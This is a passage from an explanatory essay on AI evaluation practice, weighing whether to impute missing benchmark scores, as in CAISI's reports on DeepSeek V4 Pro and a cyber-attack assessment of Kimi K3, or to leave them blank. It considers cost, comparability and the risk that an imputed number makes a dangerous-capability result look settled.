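The most obvious reason to impute a score is to save money. A single attempt at the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 assessment can use 100 million tokens, so ten attempts can use a billion. An evaluator with a small budget may be able to afford only a partial run.

Cost is a weaker reason to rely on an imputed score for CTF-Archive-Diamond. At the prices DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro in May, using CAISI's whole token budget on all 285 tasks would have cost less than $2,000, if the weights in CAISI's July report also applied in May. CAISI's rented hardware may have cost considerably more, and a technical fault could have prevented a full run whatever the cost.

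Comparability is a better argument for imputing. If a cell is left blank, readers may average whatever scores are available. A raw percentage on the attempted tasks, like the 58% in the invented example, can mislead them even more because it looks complete. An imputed score with a clear label avoids both problems.

The main argument for leaving a missing score blank is that labels marking scores as imputed get lost. Anyone who copies CAISI's May table without its footnotes will assume that the tied scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were both measured. A blank also gives evaluators a reason to finish the test. V4 Pro's weights are public, so the model was still available after May, but CAISI's July report repeats the imputed figure. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that for a one-off evaluation or a small benchmark, a full run avoids the modelling assumptions behind imputation.

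Whichever the evaluator chooses, publishing other models' results on the same subset of tasks is useful because it lets readers make a paired comparison without IRT.

An imputed score seems better than a blank in a general comparison of models, if it is clearly labeled and shown with an interval. When the score would inform a decision about a dangerous capability, the report should leave the cell blank or mark it "incomplete" until someone has run the missing tasks, because a number makes an open question look settled.
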